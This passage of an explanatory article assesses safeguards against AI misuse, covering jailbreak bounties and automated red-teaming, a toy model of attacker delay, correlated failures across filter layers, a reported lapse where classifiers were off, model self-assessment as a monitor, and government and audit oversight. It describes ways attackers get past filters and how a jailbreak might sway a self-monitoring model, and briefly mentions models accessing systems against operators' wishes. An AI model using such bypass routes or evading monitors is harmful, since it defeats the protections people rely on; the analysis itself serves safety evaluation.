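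The testers in the example only have to match novices, but a filter on hacking must also withstand criminal groups and governments. Even good human testers may be too slow to show how quickly a filter can fail. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human bounty submission in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic has not yet published the details, so it is unclear whether an outsider could build something similar. If one could, a safety case based on bounty results would greatly overestimate how long the filter would delay an attacker.

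Clymer and colleagues also make assumptions about attackers that may not hold. They treat attempts as independent and assume that a novice facing safeguards makes the same requests in the same order as a novice facing none. Real attackers can share a technique, or have a second model do the parts that the filter blocks. The researchers acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the numbers cautiously enough to compensate.

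That may be difficult, because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or when they give up. If half the remaining attackers in the invented example quit every eight weeks instead of every four, the harm added by the filtered model rises from $15 million to $94 million, even though the filter is just as strong. Choosing the most pessimistic value for every number would avoid underestimates but could make nearly every release look unacceptable. The researchers describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

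The comparison with a world without the model can also mislead. Suppose another public model would let the same attackers finish in 20 weeks. They would then succeed about three times a year without Fable, and Fable would add nothing if its filter made the work take 24 weeks. If the time to bypass Fable halved, Fable would again be the faster choice and would add about $31 million.

An expected value also does not show how the harm is distributed. A certain loss of $15 million a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $15 billion have the same expected value, but a government could reasonably accept the certain loss and not the risk of the larger one.

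Despite these problems, the calculation is worth doing, because someone who distrusts the result can identify the number they dispute and see how much it affects the result. The calculation is better suited to comparing changes, such as a stronger filter and a faster response to new jailbreaks, than to showing that the total harm is below a particular sum.

### Why layers fail together

Developers do not rely on a single safeguard. Under defence in depth, an attacker who gets past one layer still faces another. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, they miss only 1% together, provided that their failures are independent. The general rule is

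share missed by both = *m* × *c*

where *m* is the share that one layer misses and *c* is the share of those missed attacks that the other layer also misses. If the failures are independent, *c* is 10%. If the layers have exactly the same weaknesses, *c* is 100%, and the second layer adds nothing.

Failures can be related even if neither layer affects the other. Suppose that one attack in ten uses an unusual disguise. Each layer misses 55% of the disguised attacks and 5% of the rest, which is 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, together they miss 3.25% of all attacks, more than three times the 1% expected if their failures were unrelated overall. Attackers who notice that the disguise works will switch to it, and about 30% of their attacks will then get past both layers.

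Two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share weaknesses. Combining a probe with a classifier helps because their errors overlap less. But a request whose text doesn't reveal its purpose can get past every layer that judges only the text.

A filter with several stages does not always provide several layers of protection. In the two-stage design that Anthropic uses, the second classifier receives only what the first stage flags, so it cannot catch attacks that the first stage misses. If each stage misses 10% of the attacks it receives, the whole filter misses 19%.

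Layers can also depend on the same piece of software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic, had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no record of suspicious exchanges to examine. Multiplying the miss rates of the filter and the later review would have given a badly wrong result for this traffic.

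The Anthropic incident undermines another part of the example safety case. Clymer and colleagues argue that safeguards will stay in place partly because nobody outside the developer seems able and motivated to remove them, but Anthropic's own software removed safeguards by accident.

### Bans, repairs and later review

Safeguards that use different information are less likely to fail together. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey from a research centre on AI governance, distinguishes changes to the model, such as filtering its training data, from monitoring and access control around it. A reviewer who can see an account's payment details and earlier conversations may notice an attacker whose latest request passed the filter.

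Bans work by slowing the attacker down. In the invented example, bans that added four weeks to the 24 would halve the number of successful attacks. Bans do much less against an attacker with a supply of stolen accounts.

Rapid repair limits how long a jailbreak remains useful. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. In a test, a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests in one day, while a real attacker might have time to act on only a few answers before the repair. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest repairing the system during the test after every few successful requests, as well as every 24 hours.

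Both measures depend on detection, because a developer can't ban an attacker or repair a weakness that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. All but one of the cases involved weaker models, but this is weak evidence that Fable's filters work, because Fable was public for only about two months of that period.

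Anthropic is extending its monitoring and aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates possible cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, starting with some of its products. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* on 24 November that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring system for customers who keep their own data, had entered public beta.

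### When the model reviews its own conversation

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a further layer that the company had been using since June. It adds a short instruction after each of Claude's answers that tells the model to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm the request involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This adds little computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

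On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of all harmful conversations, depending on how many it flags of the 20% that the stronger classifier misses.

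A flag sends a conversation to review instead of blocking it, but at 10 million conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate would still produce about 100,000 flags on harmless conversations. The priority scores therefore matter as much as the flags.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that has fooled the model may also influence its review of the conversation. A small separate classifier understands less, but the jailbreak has not already persuaded it to cooperate. The objection is plausible, though a model that continues with a harmful task may still recognise it as harmful when asked directly. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so the methods do not all miss the same cases.

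The overall 78% doesn't show whether the safeguards are adequate, because it combines conversations in which Claude refused with those in which a jailbreak worked. For defence in depth, the important number is the share that self-assessment flags among harmful conversations that got past every earlier safeguard. Anthropic could measure this on the successful attacks its red teams have collected.

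### Government testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which explained why it was setting up AISI (then called the AI Safety Institute), said that developers' safety research followed no common standard. It also argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge.

Such knowledge can improve a filter without becoming public. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. It prepared the list at a security classification that let Anthropic's staff see it and use it to build a classifier.

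Secrecy also limits what outsiders learn. AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods, and CAISI's judgement of Fable 5's safeguards was made public without figures. AISI is not a regulator, and its tests have no fixed score that a model must reach before release. When the US government made Fable's availability depend on its safeguards, it published no standard that other developers could prepare to meet.

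### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a legal requirement. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. For the most capable models, the code calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code sets no minimum time to bypass or maximum attack success rate. Developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

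The code also expects independent evaluators to test these models, with some exceptions, and requires a report to the AI Office by the time of release. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Regulators can therefore examine an argument like that of Clymer and colleagues in full, but other researchers may be unable to check its numbers.

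### The auditors due by the end of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company will also form an internal team to monitor model safety by then. Minimum internal standards for safety controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

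These pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and the auditors' work itself has no deadline. The announced commitments do not set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks or require audits to be published. One stated aim of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes a model acting against its operator's wishes more than a user getting past a filter. Misuse may also be covered, since 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026) reported that the companies' plans for technical controls would include cybersecurity and biosecurity.

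An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may hesitate to give a damaging verdict, and the option of outside review does little good if nobody uses it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. He also criticises the report for leaving hacking out of its main threat models, a serious omission for anyone judging Fable's cyber filter.

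Auditors' access will matter as much as who pays them. Someone attacking the public version of Claude could not have discovered that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. Researchers at GovAI argued in September 2026 that assessors embedded in a company can better examine risks that depend on its internal systems. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such work, including who should pay the evaluators and what they should be able to see.
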